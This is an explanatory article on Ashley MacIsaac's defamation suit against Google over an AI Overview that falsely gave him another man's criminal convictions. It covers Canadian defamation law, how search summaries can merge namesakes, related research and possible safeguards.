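# Ashley MacIsaac's Defamation Lawsuit against Google over a False AI Overview

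## Ashley MacIsaac, AI Overviews and the law of defamation

In February 2026 the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for $1.5 million in damages for defamation, the legal wrong of damaging a person's reputation with words that reach other people. Two months earlier, Google Search had displayed an AI Overview about him. An AI Overview is a summary written for the results page by a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write by predicting what comes next. The summary falsely stated that MacIsaac had convictions for sexual assault, for luring a child over the internet and for assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. Because of it, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, Nova Scotia, cancelled one of his concerts, and later apologised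 to him publicly. On 29 July 2026, before a court had ruled on any part of the suit, MacIsaac ended it with a notice of discontinuance, the document a plaintiff uses to end their own civil action. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reported that the notice gives no reason and that neither MacIsaac nor Google answered questions about it.

MacIsaac comes from Creignish, a community on Cape Breton Island in Nova Scotia, and mixes Celtic fiddle music with rock and hip hop. His 1995 album *Hi How Are You Today?* went double platinum in Canada, and its single "Sleepy Maggie", with vocals in Scottish Gaelic by Mary Jane Lamond, reached number 13 on the national chart. He won two Juno Awards, the main Canadian music prizes, in 1996 and a third in 1997, and he played at the opening ceremony of the 2010 Winter Olympics in Vancouver. He lives in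 Windsor, Ontario, and sued in that province, although the cancelled concert was in Nova Scotia.

### What a reader sees in an AI Overview

An AI Overview is a passage of text that Google Search often shows when someone types in a question or a name. Google usually places it above the ordinary results, sometimes among them, and links to web pages that it offers as support. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) explains that a customised version of Gemini, the company's family of language models, writes the overviews using pages that Google's existing search systems select.

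An AI Overview differs from an ordinary search result in a way that matters for a defamation claim. An ordinary result shows the website's name, the page's title and usually a few of the page's own words, so readers can quickly see who is making a statement. An AI Overview combines material from several sites into new sentences on Google's own page. Readers have to open the links to find out which site, if any, supplied a claim.

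Users do not ask for AI Overviews and cannot switch them off. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, describes them as a core feature of Search, but users can select a "Web" filter after searching to see only text links. Google decides when a summary appears. According to its 2025 account, it shows one when the summary would add something to the usual results and it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". The account also describes efforts to keep summaries away from searches on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics. A search for a musician's name does not appear to fall into those categories, regardless of what the summary contains.

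Google warns on its help page that "AI responses may include mistakes" and, further down, that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes". It advises users to check anything important in more than one place, follow the links, and report a bad summary with the thumbs-down icon beneath it.

The notice on the results page has been shorter. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (21 November 2025) dates a small line reading "Check important info" to April 2025. It also describes a much larger notice that Google was testing at the foot of the summary, only weeks before MacIsaac's concert fell through, with the words "Double-check important information" and a button for learning more. Because the larger notice was a test, some users would have had only the small one. Both are general warnings that don't tell a reader when a particular claim about a person is doubtful.

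It is hard to say how many people take the advice and look further. The best figures come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which examined 68,879 Google searches from March 2025. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026) reports that people clicked on a conventional result in 8% of visits with a summary, against 15% of visits without one. This does not prove that the summaries caused the difference, since Google may show them for the kind of question that a sentence or two can answer. Still, in the large majority of visits with a summary, people did not click on a conventional result, and a reader who stops at the summary has no chance to discover that the underlying pages are about someone else.

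Google began offering an early version of AI Overviews in May 2023 and made the feature broadly available in the United States a year later, according to Digiday's *Google's AI Overviews reach over 2 billion monthly users*. Google launched it there at I/O, its annual developer conference. By July 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it was available in more than 200 countries and territories and 40 languages. Google's help page lists Canada among the countries where all users have access.

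The audience for AI Overviews has grown just as fast. Google reported more than a billion users in March 2025 and over 2 billion a month that July. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, put the figure at over 2.5 billion monthly active users on 19 May 2026, and Google's count for June also "exceeded 2.5 billion". Two months after the May speech, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, announced that Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational form of search, into a single experience.

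These totals count users of the feature worldwide and don't show how many people saw the false summary about MacIsaac. A court would have cared about that number because the harm done by a defamatory statement depends partly on how widely it spread.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Courts in every Canadian province except Quebec, which has a civil code, decide defamation cases under the common law, the rules judges have built up through their decisions. The modern restatement of those rules is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Grant v. Torstar Corp* (2009 SCC 61). The case arose from a *Toronto Star* article about a proposed private golf course. A jury found against the newspaper and awarded C$1.475 million. The Ontario Court of Appeal overturned the verdict, and on 22 December 2009 the Supreme Court agreed that it could not stand. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote for eight of the nine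 judges, according to York University's *Grant v Torstar Corp* (2010).

McLachlin's judgment, quoted in vLex's *Summary of Defamation Law*, requires the plaintiff to prove that the words were defamatory, that they referred to the plaintiff, and that the defendant published them. The plaintiff must prove each point on a balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not.

Words are defamatory if they would be likely to make a reasonable person think less of the plaintiff. Many lawsuits depend on this test, because an insult or a harsh review may or may not meet it. A false report that a man was convicted of luring a child is among the clearest examples of a defamatory statement.

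Proving that a statement refers to the plaintiff is usually simple when it includes his name, but takes more argument when someone else shares that name. The plaintiff then has to show that reasonable readers would have understood the statement to be about him, and details around the name, such as a profession, home town or photograph, can decide the matter.

In defamation law, a statement is published once it reaches at least one person other than the plaintiff, so a letter to a single employer is enough. If MacIsaac had been the only person to read the summary, he would have had no claim, no matter what it contained. It is harder to decide who has published a statement when a company's software puts it on a screen. Canadian judges had already faced versions of that problem with ordinary search results.

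Once a plaintiff has proved these elements, the court presumes that the words were false and that they did damage. MacIsaac would therefore not have had to prove that he had never been convicted of anything. If Google claimed that the summary was accurate, it would have had to prove it. Nor does a plaintiff need to produce a cancelled contract or a witness who now thinks less of him, though such evidence can raise the award. McLachlin acknowledged that the rule has attracted strong criticism. Under it, a publisher who printed something true may still lose if the proof is out of reach by the time of trial.

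The plaintiff also does not have to show that the defendant meant harm or was even careless, a rule known as strict liability. Courts in other provinces have adopted the rule in the same terms. Alexi's *What is the test for a defamation action?* quotes a Saskatchewan court doing so in *Rubin v. Ross* (2010), and Alexi's *What is the test for defamatory words?* quotes an Alberta court doing so in *Franchuk v. Schick* (2014). The Alberta court added that the burden then shifts to the defendant to raise a defence.

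A plaintiff in common-law Canada can in principle win a defamation claim over a language model's text without proving intent or carelessness, provided the court accepts that the company behind the program published the words. This is a considerable advantage, because it makes little sense to ask what such a program intended, and proving that its makers were careless would probably require obtaining internal records and hiring experts to interpret them.

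### Defences and damages

The oldest defence is truth, or justification, which succeeds if the defendant proves that the words were substantially true. Fair comment protects an opinion on a matter of public interest if a person could honestly hold it on the basis of true facts and the defendant did not speak out of malice. Absolute privilege covers statements in Parliament and in court proceedings, even malicious ones. Qualified privilege covers statements made without malice when the speaker has a duty or interest in making them and the listener has a matching interest in hearing them, as with a former employer's reference. Innocent dissemination protects those who merely pass material along, such as libraries and booksellers, if they neither knew of the libel nor were negligent in failing to discover it.

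*Grant* added the defence of responsible communication. Torys' *SCC creates defence of public interest responsible communication* (2009) explains that it protects a factual statement on a matter of public interest that the defendant cannot prove true, if the defendant was diligent in trying to verify it. One objection was that a person who sues over a false story wants a finding that it was false, and the defence would turn the trial into an inquiry into how well the publisher had checked it. According to the law report on vLex, the judges rejected this objection, holding that libel law had to weigh the damage to a reputation together with the publisher's conduct and the value of public debate. Dearden and Wagner note in the *Ottawa Law Review* that any libel defendant, including a blogger, may use the defence, and that the defendant bears the burden of proving it.

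If no defence succeeds, the court assesses damages. MacIsaac claimed a single sum of $1.5 million for general, aggravated and punitive damages, according to Particle's *Ashley MacIsaac Sues Google Over AI Summary*. To see how these three types differ, suppose a local newspaper wrongly reports that a baker has a conviction for fraud.

General damages compensate the baker for the harm itself, including the loss of neighbours who now avoid her shop and her distress at knowing what they think. Aggravated damages also compensate her, but for harm that the defendant's behaviour has made worse, for example if the editor answers her complaint by mocking her in the next issue. Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant and discourage others. If the editor knew the story was false and ran it to sell copies, the court can award them to the baker on top of compensation for what she lost.

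A plaintiff who seeks aggravated or punitive damages therefore has to rely on the defendant's conduct, even though strict liability makes this unnecessary for proving the defamation itself. The amount claimed is also not a guide to what a court would award. The jury in *Grant* awarded almost exactly the amount that MacIsaac later claimed, but the verdict was overturned on the first appeal.

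## December 2025: the false summary and the cancelled concert

MacIsaac offered to headline a concert at Sipekne'katik on Friday 19 December in support of Indigenous rights and self-government, according to Godin, in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler*. The First Nation was in a dispute with the government of Nova Scotia. In a press release dated 9 December, *Premier Houston, Scott Armstrong and Leah Martin, MLA’s are BANNED* (2025), its leaders barred the premier, Tim Houston, and two of his ministers from its lands. Chief Michelle Glasgow accused Houston of making laws that harmed the Mi'kmaq, the Indigenous people of the region, and of never coming to build relations with the community's elected leaders. MacIsaac already had other dates in the region that month, including a show in Charlottetown, Prince Edward Island, on 14 December,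 listed in BuzzPEI's *Ashley MacIsaac*.

### The week of the concert

The trouble began when people in the community who had seen the AI Overview complained. National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) cites MacIsaac's statement of claim for this, the document that starts a civil lawsuit in Ontario and sets out his allegations. The First Nation has not given its own account of the complaints, so it is unclear how many people complained or what they had typed into Google.

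MacIsaac found out from the chief, whose message he recalled in an interview with CTV News: "We can't have you in our community due to your past criminal convictions." Townsend recounts the interview in *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*. MacIsaac said he had no idea what the chief meant, because the police had arrested him only once, for smoking marijuana. In that case, a Saskatchewan judge gave him a 2001 absolute discharge, which in Canada means a finding of guilt without a conviction or a penalty. As far as public records show, he had no criminal convictions.

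The First Nation probably cancelled the concert between Monday 15 and Thursday 18 December, though none of the reports gives the day. MacIsaac said on Tuesday 23 December that he had learned of the summary the week before, according to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) describes a test of Google's results on Thursday 18 December. MacIsaac posted about the cancellation on social media the same week, and found that the convictions came from online articles about somebody else.

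The First Nation apologised on Friday 19 December, the day MacIsaac had been due to perform. Its executive director, Stuart Knockwood, signed a letter on behalf of the chief and council, and MacIsaac shared it with The Globe and Mail. Knockwood expressed regret for the harm to MacIsaac's reputation, livelihood and "sense of personal safety", attributed the episode to "mistaken identity caused by an AI error", and said he would be welcome to perform there in future.

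The First Nation also posted a public apology, which was online by 23 December. Godin quotes it at the greatest length. Its wording partly overlaps with the letter's, but it does not mention MacIsaac's personal safety. It attributes the decision to cancel the concert to "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search" and acknowledges that the incident may have affected members of the community.

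MacIsaac said he was grateful and would come back "when the timing is right". He did not want to set a new date immediately because the story had been shared so widely that he doubted a correction could spread as far within a week. He also did not want to bring the community bad publicity. Two days after the cancelled concert, he played at the Marigold Centre in Truro, also in Nova Scotia.

### The convictions in the summary

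The first press reports appeared on 23 December. They mostly paraphrase the summary, and their lists of offences do not match those reporters later took from the statement of claim. MacIsaac gave his own list in the interview Global News carried. In May 2026, rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026), the National Post and Tech Newsday's *Canadian musician sues Google after AI Overview falsely identified him* (2026) described the claim.

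| False statement | MacIsaac in December (Global News) | Claim, per rdnewsNOW | Claim, per National Post | Claim, per Tech Newsday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual assault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet luring | Yes | Yes, involving a child | Yes | Yes, involving a child |
| Another assault | Assaulting a woman | Assault causing bodily harm | Not listed | Assault causing bodily harm |
| Attempted assault on a minor | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
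| Sex offender registry | Yes, national | Yes, national | Yes, for 20 years | Yes, national, for life |

Some of these differences are probably only in wording. Canadian criminal law has no separate offence of assaulting a woman, so MacIsaac may have been describing in ordinary words what his lawyer later listed as assault causing bodily harm. The offence of luring always concerns someone under 18, or someone the offender believes to be under 18, so "involving a child" adds nothing to "internet luring". The attempted assault on a minor is harder to explain because it appears only in the December list, but it may be one of the "other erroneous statements" in the claim that the National Post mentions without listing.

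By contrast, the reported registry terms conflict, because a single listing cannot last both 20 years and life. Canadian courts can order either, so the terms alone don't show which report is wrong, if either is. Both could be right if the claim covers more than one version of the summary.

Google almost certainly produced more than one false summary about MacIsaac. The search on 18 December combined his name with a town connected to the other man, and it returned a statement that the musician had been "convicted of sexual assault". People at Sipekne'katik looking up a fiddler were unlikely to include that town, so they presumably found a false summary through a different search. By the time The Globe and Mail published its story, a search for his name alone no longer produced an AI-written biography, and the result for the name and town had gone too. Google said that week that AI Overviews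 change frequently. Two people who looked him up a day apart, or in different words, could have read different lists of crimes. That would explain the two registry terms, but so would a reporter's mistake, and only the summaries themselves could show which it was.

### Another man with the same surname

According to press reports, the convictions belonged to a man in Atlantic Canada whose surname is also MacIsaac. The Globe and Mail wrote that he appeared to live in Newfoundland and Labrador, and that Google's summary had mixed his history with the musician's biography.

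Several outlets reported that the two men shared a name, rather than only a surname. Wilkins, in *Musician Cancelled as AI Falsely Accuses Him of Horrific Crimes*, writes that the other man "bears the same name", and Townsend mentions articles about "someone of the same name". Neither appears to have had separate evidence for this. Wilkins was summarising the report in The Globe and Mail, which has "the same last name", and Townsend was relying on another website's account of what MacIsaac believed. In May 2026, the National Post again described a Newfoundland man with the same surname. Its reporter found that a search for that man's offences now brought up a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician.

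The better-supported account is that the two men share only a surname. This makes the mistake more surprising, since a first name and a home province would have been enough to tell them apart. It is also more worrying for other people, because far more people share a surname with someone who has a criminal record than share a full name with one.

### Google's statement

In response, Google Canada spokesperson Wendy Manton wrote to The Globe and Mail that Google's search results and AI Overviews are "dynamic" and change often to show users the most useful information. She said that when problems arise, such as when its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context", Google uses those examples to improve its systems and "may take action under our policies".

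Manton conceded that such errors happen. In the passages reporters quoted, she did not say that one had happened to MacIsaac, that the statements about him were false, or that Google was sorry. She also did not explain how the software had combined two men's histories, how long the summary had been up, or how many people had seen it. But Google had already changed its results for his name, which is hard to explain unless someone there thought they were wrong.

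Later reports describe Google's December response slightly differently. Tech Newsday quotes a spokesperson's statement that has a different opening and adds that the company invests "significantly in the quality of responses", so Google may have sent out two versions. According to the National Post, a spokesperson said in December that the false results no longer appeared, whereas The Globe and Mail states this without attribution.

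The accounts differ more seriously on whether Google apologised. The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), a short news-agency story of 23 December, reports MacIsaac as saying that Google "has since apologized for the errors". The agency's fuller story of the same date, reproduced in iNFOnews' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*, omits that line and mentions only the First Nation's apology. In his statement of claim two months later, MacIsaac alleged that Google had neither contacted him nor apologised. Most likely the first story was wrong and an editor removed the line, but MacIsaac may have first taken a message from Google for an apology and later changed his mind.

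### The harm MacIsaac described

The only documented loss is the concert of 19 December, but MacIsaac suspected there were others. He wondered whether the false information had also lost him a show in Mexico earlier in 2025, but this was speculation, and no report establishes that the summary existed then. He also worried that promoters and venues might have looked him up and quietly booked someone else. Musicians have almost no way of finding out about such cases, and Sipekne'katik was unusual in telling him why it cancelled.

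He also feared for his safety. He told The Globe and Mail that a survivor of sexual assault might read the summary, believe it and confront him. In May 2026 he recalled that when he went on stage a few days after learning of the summary, he felt a "tangible fear" of what someone in the audience might do, rdnewsNOW reported. He did not name the show, which may have been the one in Truro on 21 December or one in Sydney, Cape Breton, that *Ashbley MacIsaac’s Christmas Ceilidh at the Old Triangle* lists for 22 December without giving a year.

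MacIsaac worried about crossing borders because he tours abroad. "I could have been at a border and put in jail," he said on 23 December. The Globe and Mail linked this to United States border agents' closer scrutiny of travellers' social media. No border officer is known to have stopped him over the summary, but his fear was plausible, given that a community's leaders had just acted on the same text.

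MacIsaac had already spoken to a lawyer by then, but said he could not afford a case that might take years. He was willing to sue if a lawyer would take the case for free, because "I'm not the first and I'm sure I won't be the last".

### What each person could have checked

Google had the earliest chance to catch the error, because its systems had retrieved material on both men before anyone read the summary. The articles about the convictions presumably gave the other man's first name and where he lived. The first public warning in the press accounts is a social media post by MacIsaac, and the false statements were gone within days of the post.

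The community members who searched for MacIsaac could have followed the links in the summary, although the reports don't list them. If they led to the articles about the other man, opening one would probably have exposed the mix-up in a minute or two. The public cannot search Canada's national sex offender registry, which is a police database. Clifton van der Linden, who studies AI-generated misinformation at McMaster University in Ontario, suggested to The Globe and Mail that people might not look any further because search engines are turning "from information navigators to narrators". He said there is evidence that ordinary users treat the summaries as authoritative.

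Once the complaints reached them, the chief and council could have opened the same links or asked MacIsaac, with whom they were already in touch, about the convictions before cancelling. His denial would not have settled much, since a guilty man might deny it too, but it would have given them a reason to look for the court reports behind the summary. However, the complaints were about a man apparently convicted of luring a child, and the community event was only days away, so cancelling must have looked like the cautious choice. They corrected themselves quickly, by the Friday, but too late for the concert to go ahead.

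MacIsaac had no reason to check anything until the chief's message arrived. He has since advised people to look themselves up and "see if someone else's name comes in". This advice is sensible but limited, because the results in his case varied with the day and the search terms. He could have looked himself up, found nothing wrong, and still lost the booking because someone else saw the false summary.

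## How a search summary can attach one man's convictions to another

The mix-up of the two MacIsaacs looks like a failure of entity disambiguation, the task of working out which of several people or things with the same or similar names a text is about. Software that writes one summary from several web pages can make this mistake at more than one step.

### From a name in the search box to a summary

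For each search, Google's software first determines whether to show a summary, and often it shows none, according to *AI features and your website*, Google's guide for people who run websites.

To produce a summary, the language model may write further searches and run them all at once, a technique Google calls query fan-out. In another guide for website owners, Google gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, which might lead the model to search for "best herbicides for lawns". Nikola Todorovic, a director in Google's search division, said on a podcast that the software fetches results for each search and combines them into a single answer, according to Search Engine Journal. For a musician, the extra searches might cover his biography, concerts and recent news.

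The model then writes the summary from the pages the searches found, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. According to Google's 2025 account, the model also works alongside the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. The database could help distinguish two men because it can hold a separate entry for each, but Google does not say whether AI Overviews use it for that purpose.

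Finally, the software adds links to pages that, in Google's words, "support the information in the response". Google's models search for more supporting pages while generating the response, so a link beside a sentence may lead to a page that the model never used in writing it.

In these documents, Google does not explain how much of each page the model receives, how the software decides that two pages concern the same person, how it calculates its confidence in a summary, or whether anything checks the finished summary against the pages before it appears. Oumi, an AI company that tested the feature in 2025 and 2026, had to assume that the model received the title, address and highlighted text of each linked page. It acknowledged that Google might also supply pages that users never see.

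### Where two people can become one

Information about the wrong person can first enter the summary during retrieval, when the search engine finds pages. A search engine has to tolerate inexact queries, and Google tells website owners that its systems can recognise a relevant page even without an exact match. This helps someone who misspells a name or remembers only part of it, but it also brings up pages about other people with the same surname. The search of 18 December 2025 included a town connected to the other man and was therefore very likely to return pages about both men.

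Court reports add to the problem because they usually give the defendant's full name, age and home town once, near the top, and only the surname after that. If the software passes on a few sentences from the middle of the article, it may leave out the details that identify the man.

The model then has a request about one person and a collection of text. Unless the text or the model's instructions indicate that a second person is involved, it can easily treat all of the text as being about the first. The model writes by predicting what comes next, so after two sentences about a fiddler, it will most likely use "he" to mean the fiddler.

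The links can then make the summary look accurate, because the court report does describe a man called MacIsaac and his convictions. A reader who only glances at the report may trust the summary more.

Attributing one man's convictions to another is a hallucination in the broad sense, a statement by a language model that its sources do not support, since no article reported that MacIsaac had these convictions. Inventing a crime that appears in no source is also a hallucination, but a program that looks for it in the source pages will find nothing and can delete the claim. If the program looks for a misattributed conviction, it will find the offence, the court and the sentence accurately reported, but about a different person.

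*AIstorian lets AI be a historian* (2025), which describes a system for writing biographies of historical figures, separates facts that are missing from the references from facts that contradict them. A misattributed conviction is awkward for an automatic checker because it doesn't fit neatly into either group. The conviction is in the references, and they may contain nothing that contradicts it, because hardly any article about a musician mentions that he has no criminal record.

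### An invented example

Suppose that two fictional men from Manitoba share a surname. Owen Tarrick is a jazz pianist from Winnipeg, and Neil Tarrick is a bookkeeper from Brandon who has been convicted of fraud. Someone searches for "Owen Tarrick", and the software also searches for "Owen Tarrick biography" and "Tarrick Manitoba news". Together, the searches return six pages about Owen and two court reports about Neil.

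| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Biography of the pianist | Owen Tarrick grew up in Winnipeg and has released four albums. |
| Opening of a court report | Neil Tarrick, 52, a bookkeeper from Brandon, appeared in court on Monday. |
| Passage selected from that report | Tarrick pleaded guilty to fraud and received a two-year sentence. |
| Finished summary | Owen Tarrick is a jazz pianist from Winnipeg with four albums. He pleaded guilty to fraud and received a two-year sentence. |

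The passage the software selects leaves out the first name, age, occupation and town. The model then replaces "Tarrick" with "He", the only word in the false sentence that did not come from an accurate newspaper report. The software links the sentence to that report, under a headline such as "Tarrick jailed for fraud".

A program that compared the sentence only with the selected passage would accept it, because a Tarrick pleads guilty in that passage. Comparing it with the whole article would work better, provided the program checked who the article was about as well as what he did. The most reliable check would let the software attach a conviction to someone only if the source gives a matching detail besides the surname and no conflicting ones. Here the first name, job and town all conflict. The province matches, but a detail that general should not be enough by itself.

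Nobody has established that this happened to Ashley MacIsaac. Google never explained the error publicly, and no court heard evidence about its cause. The mix-up could have occurred at any of the points above, or earlier, if another website had already confused the two men. The model might also have drawn on its training data.

Records of the original searches, if Google kept them, might settle the question, but repeating the searches now would not, because the model has changed. PPC Land (2026) reported that Google made Gemini 3 the default for AI Overviews worldwide on 27 January 2026, the month before MacIsaac sued.

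### Experiments with shared names

Researchers had documented this weakness well before the concert at Sipekne'katik. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list people and things that share a name, to build questions such as where Michael Jordan was educated. When given documents about several Michael Jordans, the leading models of the time often merged facts about different ones.

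In a more recent study, *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a true passage about the wrong person or place misleads a model. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, including 192 about namesakes, such as two Ohio townships both called Adams. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, and looked at the questions each could already answer without documents. When the models read only a passage about the namesake, they switched to the namesake's answer 73.6% of the time. With the correct passage added, they did so 4.9% of the time.

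When the question is whether someone has a criminal record, there is often no correct passage to add. Six articles about Owen Tarrick's albums do not address whether he ever committed fraud, so the model has only the bookkeeper's court reports on that point. His case therefore looks closer to the 73.6% condition than to the 4.9% one.

However, the figure is not an estimate of Google's error rate. The models were fairly small, and each had only 42 to 73 namesake questions it could already answer. They also had to pick an answer from a list, although one option was "Insufficient information".

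In a separate test on 200 of the questions, which also covered wrong dates and places, the models identified only 62.4% of the misleading passages as irrelevant. Even when they did, they chose the misleading answer 20.3% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer.

A shared name can cause a model to confuse two people. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) describes a test in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had to decide whether two descriptions of people from the Mongol period concerned the same person. It was right 94.4% of the time with the names hidden and 88.0% with the names visible. In all 13 of its mistakes with the names visible, it treated two different people as one, and it had judged ten of those pairs correctly with the names hidden.

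Being well known may not protect someone either. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a new record belonged to a company whose existing records they could see. When shown sixteen existing records instead of one, six open-weight models wrongly accepted a similarly named company 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points more often. For two of Anthropic's Claude models, the increases were 24 and 22 points. Each extra record gives an unrelated company another word or town to match by chance. The effect did not appear in a second dataset, where one record with a full address was already enough to identify the company. The study covered French suppliers, but a musician with decades of press coverage also has many details that a stranger could share.

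Other evidence suggests that models sometimes leave a namesake out instead of merging him with another person. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested models on 500 ambiguous questions, using a mix of true, false and irrelevant documents. The best standard method gave every correct answer and no false ones only 32.6% of the time, though this score covers many kinds of mistake besides mergers. In a smaller test with only true documents, the researchers supplied one document about one namesake and up to three about the other. As the second number rose, the models more often left out the less-documented namesake. That mistake would not have harmed the pianist, because the summary would have omitted the bookkeeper.

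The strongest models also do very well once someone has sorted the material for them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports results on 2,925 questions that required a model to tell two scientists apart. Given only the names, leading models from four developers were wrong between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Given a profile of each scientist, six of the eight set-ups made no mistakes, and the worst was wrong 3.4% of the time. But somebody had already assigned the text in each profile to the right person, and in the Tarrick example nobody has done that for the court reports.

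### What Google had said about errors

Google first publicly explained errors in AI Overviews in detail in May 2024, within weeks of the American launch. Users had been sharing summaries that recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on pizza. In the blog post *AI Overviews*, the company traced the advice about rocks to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. It blamed sarcastic forum posts for other bad answers and said many of the circulating screenshots were fake.

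Google said AI Overviews generally don't make things up as other language-model products might, because it had built them to show only information backed by top web results. It said errors usually came from misreading the query or "a nuance of language on the web", or from a lack of good information. Google announced more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and on user-written content that could mislead people. It also reported finding policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced a summary. That figure covered harmful or obscene material, not factual mistakes.

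In a March 2025 document, Google repeated that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate" as other products might. It also described a higher sourcing standard for "Your Money or Your Life" queries, the searches where accuracy matters most. But in the section on AI Mode, Google acknowledged that both AI Mode and AI Overviews could "misinterpret web content or miss context". Nine months later, its spokesperson used almost the same words when reporters asked about MacIsaac.

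By December 2025, Google had publicly described the general kind of failure that may have produced the false summary. Neither document mentions confusing two people with similar names. Backing a summary with top web results does little to prevent that mistake, because a reliable court report can be about the wrong man.

### How often AI Overviews are wrong

Google's 2024 post compared the accuracy of AI Overviews with that of featured snippets, the short web page extracts Search had long displayed, but gave no percentage. The best outside figures come from Oumi, which tested AI Overviews for The New York Times. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times report, gives the results for 4,326 searches. The summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3. The October figure is the closest available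 to the week MacIsaac lost his concert.

The links became less useful over the same period. In October, they did not fully support 37% of the correct answers, and by February that share had risen to 56%. Oumi calculated that only 39% of the later summaries were both correct and fully supported, and that the linked pages supported 67% of individual claims. An unsupported claim may still be true, but a reader who follows the links to check a summary will often be unable to confirm everything in it.

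Search summaries sometimes contradict the sources they link to. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma had joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's software stated that there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's own list, which included him.

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, said that the study had "serious holes" and did not reflect what people actually search for. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions compiled by OpenAI, and Google objected that some of the official answers were wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models score about the same, within roughly three percentage points, on a corrected version that Google itself produced. That reply addresses the complaint about wrong answers reasonably well, but not the complaint about unrealistic questions.

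The study is also limited because Oumi used AI models, including one of its own, to judge the summaries and checked only a small sample by hand. The newspaper estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, apparently by applying the error rate to all of Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year, although many searches produce no summary.

More important for someone in MacIsaac's position, Oumi counted a summary as accurate if it answered the question correctly, whatever else it contained. If someone asked when a musician was born, a summary that gave the right year and then added another man's convictions would have counted as accurate. The separate check against the links should have caught the false sentence, but a checker that saw only a passage with a surname might have missed it. Oumi did not report how many errors came from confusing two people.

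### Possible safeguards and their costs

Google could withhold any summary that accuses a named person of a crime and show ordinary links instead. According to Google's help page, AI Mode already shows links when confidence in an answer's quality is too low. Google's existing limits on sensitive searches would probably not apply to a search for a musician's name, so the software would have to check the summary after drafting it.

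People with a legitimate reason to ask about a real conviction would have to read the articles themselves. A crude filter would also remove useful summaries about judges, crime writers and people whose convictions a court has overturned. Still, sending readers to the original reports seems a minor inconvenience compared with a false accusation.

A narrower safeguard is to require a matching identifier, as in the Tarrick example. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this on AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as changing a customer's order. They added a second customer with the same name and postal code to a simulated shop. When the shop's search tool returned the wrong customer first, the agents altered that person's account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then made the tool require the customer's street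 and return only an account that matched it. The agents completed almost as many tasks as they had with just one customer, provided the customer knew the street and gave it truthfully.

The same study suggests that better models will still need such a check. In a related test, the newest Claude and GPT models never acted on the wrong record when the search results signalled a second match. When the results gave no sign of one, the models acted on the record in front of them at least 93% of the time.

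News articles are messier than customer records, and many lack a second identifier that the software could use, so a strict rule would also block some true statements. Wang, Chu and colleagues found a similar problem when they told their models to use only evidence about the exact subject of the question. With only a misleading passage to read, the models gave the misleading answer to 15.1% of all the questions, down from 29.3%, but they declined to answer 77.9%, up from 12.2%. Even when they had only the correct passage, their accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

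Google could limit that loss by applying the rule only to serious allegations. *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (2026) makes a related argument about databases that automatically assign academic papers to their authors. Software that screens for misconduct can flag a researcher because the database has added someone else's papers to their profile, so such software needs stronger evidence of identity than the database alone provides. The need for stronger evidence seems even clearer with criminal convictions.

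The most thorough option is to check every sentence against its source before anyone sees it. *AIstorian* does this while it writes, so that one mistake does not lead to more. Wang, Prasad and colleagues instead had a separate copy of the model read each document, let the copies debate for up to three rounds, and used another step to combine their answers. This keeps a court report and a biography separate for longer. But with eight documents, the method could take 27 runs of the model instead of one, and on the 500 ambiguous questions it raised the best score only from 32.6% to 34.4%.

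That much extra computing would be expensive for a free service with billions of users, and people would wait longer for their results. Checking only the sentences that allege a crime would cost far less, but the checker would still need the whole article, including the line near the top with the defendant's first name.

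## What Canadian courts had decided about search engines by February 2026

When MacIsaac sued, the main Canadian rulings relevant to search engines concerned links to other people's pages, not text that a search engine had written, and the most influential of those rulings did not involve a search engine.

### Crookes v. Newton

According to 5RB's *Crookes v Newton*, Jon Newton posted an article on his website entitled "Free Speech in Canada", which mentioned that Wayne Crookes had sued another blogger for defamation. Newton linked to that blogger's site and directly to the article Crookes was suing over, but did not repeat the allegations or comment on them. Crookes then sued Newton as well. He accepted that Newton's own words were harmless, but argued that Newton had published the other blogger's words by linking to them.

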